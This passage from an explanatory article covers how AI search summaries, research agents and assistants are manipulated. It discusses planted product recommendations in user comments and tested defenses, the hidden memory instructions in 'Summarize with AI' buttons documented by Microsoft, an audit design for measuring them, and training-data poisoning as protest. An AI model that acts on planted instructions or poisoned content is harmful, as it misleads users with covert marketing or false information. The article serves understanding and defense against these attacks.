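Zhang and colleagues also tested defenses for the agent. Blocking eight sites with user-written content would stop the attack on those sites. This lowered the average quality score of reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers warn that reports get worse in a way the score misses, because they lose first-hand experience. A filter for unnatural text failed because the planted recommendations read more smoothly than genuine comments. Comparing whole reports also failed because a report with one extra recommendation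 looks much like any other report on the subject.

### How Google and OpenAI responded

Germain says both companies told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. According to BGR, Google also said its AI summaries were "99% spam-free". Even if that is true, the remaining 1% could be concentrated in the questions that marketers care about. If 2% of summaries recommended products and all the spam appeared among them, half of those summaries would be spam.

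In May 2026 Google changed its rules for websites so that spam now includes attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search engine. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may take action against sites that break the rule. Gizmodo notes that the definition of spam had not previously mentioned AI.

The rule gives Google a clearer reason to penalise a company that publishes dozens of fake rankings. It is less useful against a false comment on Reddit, because penalising Reddit would also hide millions of honest comments. Google must also find the manipulation first. The rule doesn't cover ChatGPT, and an assistant from another company can still use a page that Google has removed from its results.

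Courts may give the companies a stronger reason to act. 404 Media mentions a German ruling that Google can be liable for statements in its AI summaries. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Germain suggests that it may not protect a company whose own assistant writes a false statement.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

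Microsoft's February 2026 report on "Summarize with AI" buttons concerns the notes that an assistant keeps about one user. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found just over 50 distinct prompts containing hidden instructions. That figure doesn't show how many people received or clicked them. The search also missed buttons on websites that nobody had linked to by email.

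All 31 companies behind the prompts were real businesses, including health and financial services and a security company. Companies in 14 industries used such buttons, probably because ready-made tools for adding them to a website were freely available.

A click may have no effect, because the assistant may refuse to store the instruction, or store it and then ignore it when the user asks for advice. Microsoft says the technique's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot. It did not publish a success rate. Its examples of a business losing its reserves and a parent getting bad advice about a game are invented.

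An audit could measure the effect with two sets of new accounts, one with the planted note and one without. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain accounting program in 8 of 100 answers without the note and in 30 of 100 with it. The note would account for about 22 extra recommendations per 100 questions. To estimate how many people got this recommendation because of the note, researchers would also need to know how many people had the note and how often they asked about accounting software. An audit that uses only new accounts without the note would not detect the problem, because the note doesn't change the model itself.

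### False text as protest

Some people publish false text because they want AI companies to train on it. Many object that the companies use people's writing without permission or payment, and hope to make scraping more expensive or less useful. Others want to hold back AI. Poison Fountain, a project that The Register reported on in January 2026, encourages website owners to supply faulty code to the programs that collect training data. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. They drew encouragement from the 250-document study.

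That study did not test faulty code. Developers can screen code by running it automatically and discarding whatever fails, though subtle mistakes may survive.

Because of filtering, the obstacle that TechRadar pointed to, poisoning may also harm the wrong people. A large company can afford better filters, but a university or small developer that relies on public datasets may not be able to. False text on a public website can also mislead readers and search assistants immediately, even if no model ever learns from it.

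The false DuckDuckGo summary about Donald Trump may have come from look-up alone. To show an effect on training, the protesters would need to record what they published and compare it with similar statements they had kept private, as in the coin-toss test. That comparison isn't possible when thousands of volunteers post whatever nonsense they like.
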